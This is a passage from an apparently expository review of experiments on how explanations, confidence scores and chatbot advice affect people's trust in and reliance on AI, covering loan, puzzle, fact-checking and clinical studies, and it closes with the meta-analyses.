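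In the second experiment, nine new people saw a bar chart of how much each fact about the person had contributed to the prediction. They switched about equally often at every confidence level, much like people who received no extra information (p = 0.66 for the overall difference). The researchers had thought that the chart might not clearly favor either answer when the AI was unsure, and that people would then be more careful.

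Nine people are too few to show that explanations have no effect. Zhang and colleagues compared the nine who saw explanations with groups of nine from the first experiment, which gives a margin of error of about one standard deviation. They also recruited the explanation group separately, so people were not randomly assigned to see explanations. But groups of the same size were enough to show a clear effect of confidence scores, and people who saw the scores switched significantly more often than those who saw charts. The safer conclusion is that a single number was more helpful than the chart for deciding when to follow this AI. To get the same warning from the chart, people would have had to weigh the bars on each side against each other.

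Knowing when the AI was unsure did not make people's final answers more accurate. The AI was right in 75 percent of the cases, compared with 65 percent for participants working alone, and it was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. Even when a low confidence score indicated that the AI might be wrong, participants' own answers were usually no better. In Guo and colleagues' terms, participants had little to gain from telling good advice from bad.

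These results seem to conflict with Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that confidence scores barely changed how often people followed a model. The difference may arise because Rechkemmer and Yin gave one group mostly low scores and another group mostly high ones, while Zhang and colleagues showed each person the full range. People may use a score mainly to compare one case with another, and someone who sees mostly high scores has little to compare them with.

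### Explanations that changed behavior but not ratings

In their 2023 experiment, Scharowski and colleagues asked people to set a price for subletting each of six apartments. Participants named a price, saw a recommendation from a supposed AI, and then set a final price. One group saw which features had mattered most to the recommendation, a second saw counterfactuals showing what would have changed it, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers analyzed data from 380 of the 798 people who finished, excluding the rest mostly for failing control questions.

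The recommendation was always 10 to 20 percent above or below the participant's own first price, so there was no correct answer and accuracy could not be varied. The second factor was whether the recommendation was to raise or lower the price, and each participant received three of each.

| | No explanation | Most important features | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, raise price | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
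| Weight of advice, lower price | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Overall trust (1–7) | 5.01 | 4.95 | 5.10 |

Counterfactuals significantly increased the weight of advice when the AI recommended a lower price (p = 0.02), but had no effect when it recommended a higher one. Trust did not differ significantly among the groups. The researchers suggest that participants feared losing a tenant more than they hoped for extra rent, so explanations could persuade them to ask for less but not for more.

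This interpretation needs testing in a new experiment. Explanations had no significant effect when averaged over both directions. The researchers split the data after seeing that the effects differed, and they did not report a test of the interaction itself. The questionnaire came at the end and covered all six apartments, so the ratings might not have shown a small change in how people treated three of them. Because no price was correct, greater reliance was neither better nor worse.

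*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) varied both accuracy and explanations. In the experiment, 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position after being shown each applicant's résumé and an algorithm's score. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong in the same way. In one example, it showed an applicant's English lowering his score, although his résumé listed him as fluent. The researchers hoped that people would notice such contradictions.

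People noticed that something was wrong with the low scores. On average, their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points out of 100 when it was wrong and by 15 when it was right, and they trusted it less when it was wrong (2.5 against 3.0 out of 5). But explanations had a harmful interaction with accuracy. People who saw a chart stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw none, while the chart made no significant difference for accurate scores.

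The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but were almost unrelated to how much they said they trusted it. Participants rated their trust after every applicant, so a delay between decision and rating can't explain the difference between ratings and behavior. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation persuaded people, whatever its content. However, they had not planned this analysis, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for an interaction, while the test statistic corresponds to about 0.007. The result is still fairly strong, but it needs a preregistered replication. They also tested only scores that were much too low, and people may react differently to small errors or to scores that are too high.

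### People who reported trust but seldom delegated

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) measured behavior more strictly, by having people choose whether to delegate a decision without seeing the AI's answer. Its 360 participants classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. In a training phase with five mushrooms, everyone saw charts of which features influenced the AI's predictions, and about half could also change the features and see how the prediction changed. The test phase had no explanations. For each of 20 mushrooms, participants could answer themselves or delegate to an AI that was right on 16. A correct answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group.

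Participants delegated only 35 percent of the decisions. They were wrong in 44.8 percent of the cases they kept, while the AI was wrong in 19.7 percent of those it received. With the larger penalty, a correct answer added 15 points and a wrong one subtracted 25, so participants lost about 3 points per decision on average when they answered themselves and gained about 7 when they delegated. Yet after the test, most people said they tended to trust the AI, and their reported trust had risen since the training phase. The researchers conclude that stated trust and trusting behavior differ substantially.

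The experiment doesn't show how much people's delegation differed from their stated trust, because it measured delegation as a share of decisions and trust on a five-step scale from distrust to trust. No rate of delegation clearly corresponds to "a tendency to trust", and the researchers did not formally test the difference between the two measures. The final rating also came after 20 rounds of feedback, whereas the 35 percent delegation rate includes early rounds, when people had little evidence about the AI. Comparing the final rating with delegation in the last few rounds would be fairer.

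A better indication is how weakly the two measures were related. How often a person delegated was significantly related to their final trust rating but, judging from the published statistics, accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in it. People could honestly report some trust and still make most decisions themselves because they believed they would do better. Nearly nine in ten said they knew little or nothing about mushrooms, but after a short lesson and five practice rounds they may have overestimated what they had learned.

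The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of explanations, because it had no group without them. Being able to change the features did not significantly affect delegation or trust after training, and the size of the penalty did not significantly affect delegation. The penalty result suggests that modestly raising the stakes may not be enough to bring people's behavior into line with an AI's accuracy.

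### A loan-approval study with fifteen people

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports a much larger benefit from explanations. Participants in a loan-approval game worked with two AIs, one about 90 percent accurate and the other about 65 percent. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with more detailed explanations and 4.22 when people could question the system.

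In principle, this is the right design for the loan officer's problem, but only 15 people took part, or about four in each of the four explanation conditions. The paper describes the sample as large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but detecting one across four groups usually takes about 180 people, even at the ordinary 5 percent significance level. It also gives the number of loan scenarios as 5 in one place and 15 for each AI in another.

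The reported significance is also doubtful, because with 15 independent people, the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.11, above the 0.05 threshold. Counting each person's ratings of the two AIs as coming from two separate people would make the difference significant, but it would overstate the evidence.

The main question is whether interactive explanations raised trust only in the good AI, which would be useful, or equally in both the good and the bad AI, which would not. Even a larger sample would not answer it, because the published averages combine the two AIs. Sunny calls the study exploratory, and it is best used as a pilot for a larger experiment that reports trust in each AI separately and records what people do.

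### When explanations raise or lower trust

The experiments with reasonably large groups give no good evidence that explanations raise self-reported trust in general. They fit better with the idea that an explanation's effect on trust depends on what people would have assumed without it. If people assume that an accurate AI reasons sensibly, an odd explanation can lower their trust, while a sensible one only confirms what they thought. This would account for the effect of the senseless boxes in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, and for the highlighted words that lowered trust in Papenmeier and colleagues' best classifier.

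Explanations may raise trust most when people start out skeptical or can't check the AI's answers. Experiments with tweets or photographs of cats are poor tests of this, because participants can judge the AI by its answers. A loan officer can't, so a plausible explanation could influence her much more, even if it misrepresented how the classifier reached its answer or the classifier was inaccurate.

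The evidence more often suggests that explanations increase reliance, but only when a very accurate classifier provides faithful highlights, when counterfactuals support a lower price, or when charts accompany a wrong score. In two of these cases, the explanation made people follow errors more. None of the experiments found an interaction in which explanations led people to trust or follow a good AI more and a poor AI less, but most had too few participants to rule one out.

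### Why ratings and behavior can move apart

An explanation gives people information about the case as well as about the AI. Suppose a chart draws the loan officer's attention to a $14,000 debt she had overlooked. She may change her answer because of the debt even if the rest of the chart makes the classifier look crude, so she would rely on the classifier more despite trusting it less. The same could have happened with the tweets. A highlighted word might convince someone that a tweet was offensive and also make the classifier seem to react to single words without understanding them. This would explain the contrast at 97 percent accuracy without assuming that people act thoughtlessly, although the contrast is uncertain.

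Behavior also depends on people's confidence in their own judgment, which may be why so few people delegated to the AI in the mushroom experiment. An explanation that taught people about mushrooms could make them more confident in themselves and more impressed with the AI, so that they delegated less but trusted it more.

People's reported trust in an algorithm can correlate with how closely they follow it, even when an explanation changes only one of the two. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, people who trusted the algorithm more stayed closer to its scores, with a correlation of −0.52 between trust and distance from the score. Explanations changed how far people stayed from wrong scores but left trust almost unchanged. A trust questionnaire may therefore miss an explanation's effect on behavior even when trust and behavior are highly correlated.

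Measurement error accounts for some of the apparent gap between trust and reliance. If a questionnaire has reliability r₁ and a behavioral measure has reliability r₂, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂). With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, even a perfect relationship between trust and reliance would produce an observed correlation of only 0.52. Questionnaires often reach a reliability of 0.9, but behavioral measures may be based on very few decisions. Papenmeier and colleagues' best classifier gave each person at most one such decision.

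## Experiments in which a chatbot's answers are made wrong

Most of the AIs in the experiments described so far gave a label, a price or a score, and any explanation came separately, as a chart or a set of highlights. A chatbot can give an answer and explain it in the same few sentences. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from huge amounts of existing text.

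A chatbot's wrong answers are as well written as its right ones. An article by Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes an adviser that sounds confident, shows few signs of doubt and rarely says that a subject is outside its area. The chatbot also generates the reasons for its answer, so when the answer is wrong, the reasons usually still support it. By contrast, a chart of what influenced a loan classifier might at least show that it had relied on something odd.

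Many participants have asked chatbots hundreds of questions before joining an experiment and will judge the one they are given partly by that experience, whereas few have used a loan classifier before. In daily life, people also choose whether to ask a chatbot at all. An experiment that allows this choice is more realistic, but its results are harder to interpret.

Researchers can control a chatbot's accuracy much as they control a classifier's, by selecting cases it gets wrong or scripting its answers. They can also give it hidden instructions to defend an answer they chose in an otherwise normal conversation.

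### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used hidden instructions in three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

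In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 359 people at a university laboratory to work alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window on the survey page. For each question, they randomized whether the chatbot gave the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in either case. Participants could ask it anything, ignore it or overrule it.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was correct and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

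### Who chose to ask

The 79.8 percent figure covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. Someone who recognizes the trick in the bat-and-ball question has little reason to ask about it, so the figure leaves out many cases in which a person would have caught the error. People who trusted AI more also consulted the chatbot more often and followed its wrong answers more often. If everyone had been shown the chatbot's wrong answer, a smaller share would probably have followed it.

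The figure also doesn't show how many errors the chatbot caused. The chatbot's wrong answer, ten cents, is one that many people give without help, and Shaw and Nave did not record participants' first answers, so nobody can tell who had already settled on it.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both problems because it includes every question, whether or not the person consulted the chatbot. People working alone answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, to 71.0 percent, when the chatbot was set to be right, and lowered it by 14.3 points, to 31.5 percent, when the chatbot was set to be wrong.

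These results also give an estimate of the effect on people who asked. If an unused chat window makes no difference, the whole loss must come from the 52.8 percent of questions on which people consulted the wrong chatbot. The loss on those questions was then

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points.

The same calculation for correct advice gives a gain of about 46 points. In 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, people repeated its answer about 80 times but made only an estimated 27 more errors than they would have alone. The assumption behind this estimate is plausible because, in the second experiment, people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people who had no chatbot.

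### Confidence, time limits and rewards

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. Some of this increase was justified, because people with access answered about 51 percent of the questions correctly on average across right and wrong advice, compared with 46 percent for people without it. If their ratings were estimates of the percentage of questions they had answered correctly, they overestimated by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it.

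In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per question made people less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at choosing which advice to follow. About half of the 450 people in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

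| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When people were given a reward and feedback, the share of wrong advice they overruled rose from 20 to 42 percent, and they followed correct advice slightly more often. People can therefore catch some of a chatbot's errors when they have a reason to look for them. Because they received the reward and feedback together, the experiment can't show which helped. People's accuracy without the chatbot also improved by 22 points, so they may have overruled it more often because they solved more puzzles themselves. The gap between their accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong barely changed, from 38 points to 36.

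These experiments don't show how much thought people gave to the advice. Across all three, people gave the chatbot's answer in 73 percent of the consultations where it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave classified these cases as surrender. But someone who reads the rationale carefully and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies the answer without reading the rationale. "Surrender" is therefore an interpretation of the result, and a think-aloud study would test it better.

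### Questions that the AI cannot answer

Shaw and Nave instructed their chatbot to give wrong answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, instead looked for questions that a model would get wrong without being told to. They wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because these details rarely appear in the text that models learn from. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

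The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer any question. In the first, people declined 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people declined 44 percent of the questions without the AI and 3 percent with it.

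The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Half the participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. People chose whether to see the AI's advice in the third and fourth experiments, but it appeared automatically in the fifth.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
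| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

These percentages include everyone in each group, so people's choices about whether to ask cannot bias them. The effect was also about as large when people could not choose whether to ask.

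The advice replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" responses. In the fourth experiment, people with no AI and no money at stake answered 68 percent of the questions and got 41 percent of those right. People with the AI answered 98 percent and got 11 percent of those right. They gave fewer correct answers in total, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have answered correctly.

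People with the AI were also much more confident. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, when no money was at stake, people without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and people with it at 75.9. Those without the AI declined more questions, but this can't explain the gap. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero every time they declined, their average for the remaining questions would have been only about 36.

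Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, they asked for advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often, and gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to encourage "I don't know" when people had access to an AI, but none of the three experiments supported this. Even with money at stake, people relied on the AI too much. Judging from the published percentages, those with the AI lost about six cents per question in the fourth experiment, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

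Whether it was sensible to rely on the AI depends on what participants knew when they did so. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know which model they were using, and when the researchers tried three better-known models, they often got every question right except the hardest. Someone who expected similar performance had good reason to answer, because the payment scheme made it worth giving any answer that seemed more than 50 percent likely to be right. An average confidence of 76 would have been about right for a chatbot that answers three questions in four correctly.

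The experiments show that people had no effective way of noticing that this chatbot was much worse than that, but they don't show why. Marcoccia and colleagues say people may have trusted the AI, felt safer committing to an answer that was already on the screen, or mistaken fluent writing for knowledge. Measuring trust alongside the answers would help separate these explanations.

### A paradox that became weaker in revision

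A chatbot's reasons may persuade people without helping them judge its answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on an AI without improving their decisions. The revised version, from August, concludes more modestly that the best form of help depends on the task.

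The main evidence for the paradox came from an experiment in which 27 people tried to identify the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. This increase in confidence was statistically significant but small. The extra time may have contributed to it, since no group answered a third time without an explanation.

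The second experiment compared different kinds of help with similar puzzles. The researchers assigned 100 people to five groups of 20, one of which had no AI. The AI was right on six of each person's ten puzzles. People who saw explanations written by a language model corrected 16.2 percent of its errors, while people who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option corrected 37.5 percent. The paper's first version reported that the groups differed significantly in how many errors they corrected, but in the revision the difference is not significant (p = 0.055).

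With only 20 people in each group and four AI errors per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. But its design also weakens the claim that written explanations hid errors. The explanations and the probabilities came from different AIs, which may have made different mistakes. To correct an error, people also had to find the right answer, and those without AI solved only 24.6 percent of the puzzles. Some people may have doubted the AI's answer but failed to find a better one.

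In the third experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, again with an AI that was right on six out of ten.

| Help beside the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

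The language model's explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and final accuracy was higher than the AI's own 60 percent. The earlier experiments with classifiers did not find this pattern. The gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence that people corrected more errors is weaker, because the paper gives the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. The first version had a similar duplication in its results for the visual puzzles. In the raw counts, people corrected 38 of 80 errors with the language model's explanations, compared with 22 of 80 with no explanation.

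Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal problems because people can compare each step with the question, whereas on a visual puzzle they have to translate the words into shapes. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different AIs and different participants, which could also have affected the results.

### Giving people something to check

People can judge an explanation more easily when the evidence is beside it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on each of eight factual claims or do more research. The AI was right about four. Participants could open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

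People used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure, so they did not detectably increase over-reliance. But they did lead people to check less. 83 percent of people without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with explanations.

Warren and colleagues say the documents helped people evaluate the AI, but every group could open them, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing "do more research". For both reasons, the 36 percent here is not comparable with the 80 percent for people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot.

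In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document and were about as accurate. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. The explanations may have done more harm here than in the fact-checking experiment because they replaced the evidence instead of accompanying it.

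The fact-checking experiment also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the source of the 0.425 correlation between trust and following an AI's recommendations. Warren and colleagues report the same overall correlation but negative correlations within the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall and within-group results can't both be right, because the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in following the AI. The three negative figures average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and using the documents, so they may be mislabeled.

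### The reasoning people like and the errors they find

Many chatbots now show reasoning steps before the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of these steps affects how well people find mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, and inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for errors and said which format they preferred.

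| Format | Preferred it | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check plain reasoning better. Their evidence only partly supports this. The most popular format was preferred by just two more people than plain reasoning was. Each person judged only one solution per format for errors, so the false alarm rates are based on very few cases. The rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent would fit two false alarms in 26 cases and five in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

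The gap between plain reasoning and plans in locating errors is much larger. But the researchers had to write the errors separately for each format, so some may have been easier to spot. People who saw a series of smaller problems located almost as many errors as those who saw plain reasoning, so structure in general doesn't seem to make errors harder to locate.

### Expectations from outside the experiment

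People's expectations of chatbots come from what they hear about them as well as from using them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models.

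People who watched the companion video did not trust the models' answers more than those who watched the tool video; average trust was 4.31 out of 7 in the first group and 4.77 in the second. Seeing a chatbot as more like a person is therefore different from expecting it to be right. In a follow-up with 604 people, those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

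The chatbot's answers did not depend on which video people had seen, so a description alone changed how people used them. Instructions in other experiments that introduce a chatbot as an "assistant" or a "partner" may therefore affect trust before anyone asks it a question. However, participants could probably guess what the videos were meant to do, which may have influenced their ratings more than their use of the answers.

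### Following an adviser that is usually right

One objection to experiments in which a chatbot is wrong half the time or almost always is that they put people in a situation they rarely meet and count their normal habit as a failure. People have learned from experience that chatbots are usually right about ordinary questions, so it is sensible to follow their advice. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, and say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

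Shaw and Nave's own results support the objection. If people behave the same way however often the chatbot is right, and it is right in a proportion a of cases, the expected accuracy of people with access to it is

31.5 + 39.5a percent.

When a is above 0.36, this exceeds the 45.8 percent that people achieved alone. With a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time, people would answer about 69 percent of the questions correctly, so the habit that Shaw and Nave call surrender would help them a lot.

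Checking also takes effort, and how much checking is worthwhile depends on the error rate. Suppose the loan officer uses a chatbot to summarize applicants' files, and checking a summary takes $2 worth of her time and catches half of the errors. If e is the error rate and L is the cost of an error she misses, checking is worthwhile when 0.5 × e × L is more than $2. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, she should check whenever an error would cost more than $8. If it is wrong in one case out of 50, that threshold rises to $200.

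But by the same calculation, the officer should check even a chatbot that is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, because a bad loan costs far more than $200. Rare errors can do great harm in lending, medicine or law, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people will catch them. An experiment with many errors measures how often people notice one, which researchers need to know whatever the error rate.

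*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people learn that a chatbot is unreliable. Participants first answered 30 hard questions alone, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and updated their answers. Everyone had to talk to the chatbot, which avoids the selection problem, and comparing the first and updated answers shows whom it persuaded. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on it.

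When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong only 21 percent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which did not differ significantly. People therefore adjusted their reliance to the chatbot's accuracy only when they saw the correct answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which people do no better than guessing, so participants were unlikely to spot the errors from their own knowledge. On easier questions, they might have learned how accurate the chatbot was without feedback.

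In another of their experiments, chatbots persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers. People may have trusted the chatbots more, or the chatbots may just have argued better.

The objection doesn't undermine the main causal finding. Random assignment shows that a chatbot's wrong answer leads people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, and Marcoccia and colleagues' results show that it can also replace a justified "I don't know". But the experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, or that people who follow a chatbot are being careless. They also don't support a general claim that explanations written by a language model increase over-reliance, since such explanations improved decisions on the logic questions and made no significant difference in the fact-checking experiment.

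It is also unclear whether experiments with frequent errors overestimate or underestimate people's gullibility. Someone who sees several obvious mistakes may become more careful, so the experiments could underestimate how often people miss a rare one. To find out, researchers would have to make errors rare, which is expensive. If a chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time, about 87 percent of people who ask it seven questions will see no errors. But 1,000 people who each ask 20 questions would see about 400 errors in total, enough to estimate the share that people notice to within about five percentage points.

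## Pooled results and studies outside the laboratory

Many experiments on explanations had too few participants to detect a modest effect. One remedy is a meta-analysis, in which researchers collect the studies on a question, convert each result to a common scale and calculate a weighted average.

### How pooling works

Suppose one study has 20 people in each of two groups and finds that explanations raise trust by 0.5 standard deviations. Another has 200 in each group and finds a rise of 0.1. The simple average is 0.3, but the second result is much more precise and should count for more. The usual weight for a study is

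w = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the variance of the study's result due to chance (about 2/n for n people per group), and τ² is the variance of the true effect between studies. If the true effect is the same everywhere, τ² is zero and the weighted average is 0.14. If τ² is 0.04, the small study gets relatively more weight and the average is 0.21. Random-effects models, which allow for variation in the true effect, suit this field because the tasks, AIs and explanations differ between studies.

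Results converted to a common scale can still measure different things. Suppose explanations raise questionnaire scores by 0.3 standard deviations in ten studies and lower agreement with the AI by 0.3 standard deviations in ten others. The pooled effect on "trust" could then be zero, even though explanations affected both measures.

### Explanations and trust in 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. Atf and Lewis describe this correlation as moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. "Weak" seems more accurate, since explainability would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

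The narrow interval applies to the average correlation, and a new study's result could fall well outside it. About 78 percent of the variation among the results was beyond what chance would produce, and the estimated variance between studies (τ²) was 0.009. These figures imply that the true correlation in most settings lies between 0 and 0.4.

The correlation is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how Atf and Lewis converted each study's findings into a correlation. Sixty of the studies used surveys, and 30 used interviews or observation, which do not normally produce one. In an experiment, a correlation can express the difference in trust between people who saw explanations and people who did not, but in a survey it may only show that people who call a system understandable also call it trustworthy. Someone who likes the system for another reason, such as its polished screens,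 could rate it highly on both.

If every study had been an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a difference of

2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 standard deviations.

In the controlled experiments on hotel reviews and apartment prices, differences in self-reported trust were close to zero. The survey correlations included in the pooled studies may explain part of the difference between these results and the pooled results, although the pooled studies also covered many other tasks and systems.

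Even a reliable increase in trust would not show that explanations help people, since an explanation that exposed a poor classifier's faults would be helpful but would lower the pooled correlation between explanations and trust. To test whether explanations lead people to trust accurate systems more and inaccurate ones less, a meta-analysis would have to pool the interactions between explanations and accuracy, which few studies have measured well. Atf and Lewis argue that making AI systems trustworthy matters more than raising trust in them.

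### Explanations and the quality of decisions

If explanations help people tell good advice from bad, they should improve people's decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles to test whether they do. All of the studies measured the share of yes-or-no decisions that people got right, so this meta-analysis avoids the problem of combining different outcome measures.

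People who received an AI's advice with explanations did better than people without any help, by 0.52 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). That gain includes the effect of the advice itself. Compared with people who received the same kind of advice without explanations, they did better by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, advice with explanations raises accuracy by about six points over working alone and about one point over advice without explanations.

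Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment and the removal of participants after assignment. The extra benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, which was not significantly different from zero. The ratings were lenient in one respect, because a study without a preregistered plan could still count as low risk if it had no other problems.

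Feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations did not differ significantly in effect. Apart from a few outliers, results for the added benefit of explanations were fairly consistent. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons, the share of variation between results that was not due to chance fell from 50 to 15 percent. That makes it less likely that the small average results from many large benefits and many large harms cancelling out.

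Explanations may change how people judge an AI's advice even when accuracy barely improves. When an AI is much better than its users at a task, choosing when to overrule it can add little accuracy, as Guo and colleagues showed for one set of hotel reviews. Haag could not examine the role of trust because most of the studies had no suitable measure of it. Still, if explanations raise trust overall but barely improve decisions, much of the added trust probably does not reflect a better sense of when the AI is right.

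### What happens with doctors

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviews ten studies, selected from 778 screened articles, that tested explanations on practicing clinicians and measured trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

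Counting studies in this way gives a study of two physicians the same weight as a study of hundreds. Two of the three studies that found no effect had only two and 13 participants, so they could have missed even a large effect. Some of the positive results are also weak. In one study, 70 percent of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but the question was leading, and people are poor judges of what changed their attitudes. Another study reported an increase without clearly stating how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

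In a larger and more informative X-ray study, Gaube and colleagues showed 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists X-rays with and without marks explaining the advice. The marks had little effect on trust in either group. The non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately with the marks (p = 0.042), while the radiologists did not improve significantly (p = 0.12). This fits the idea that an explanation helps most when it supplies knowledge people lack, but those two p-values alone do not show that the effect differed between the groups.

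In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept an AI's recommendations when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help the practitioners spot wrong recommendations. Earlier interviews by the same team, led by Naiseh, suggest that this is because clinicians do not always use their professional knowledge to check explanations. Some skipped explanations that slowed them down or seemed redundant, and others read them only to confirm what they already thought.

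### Whom the experiments represent

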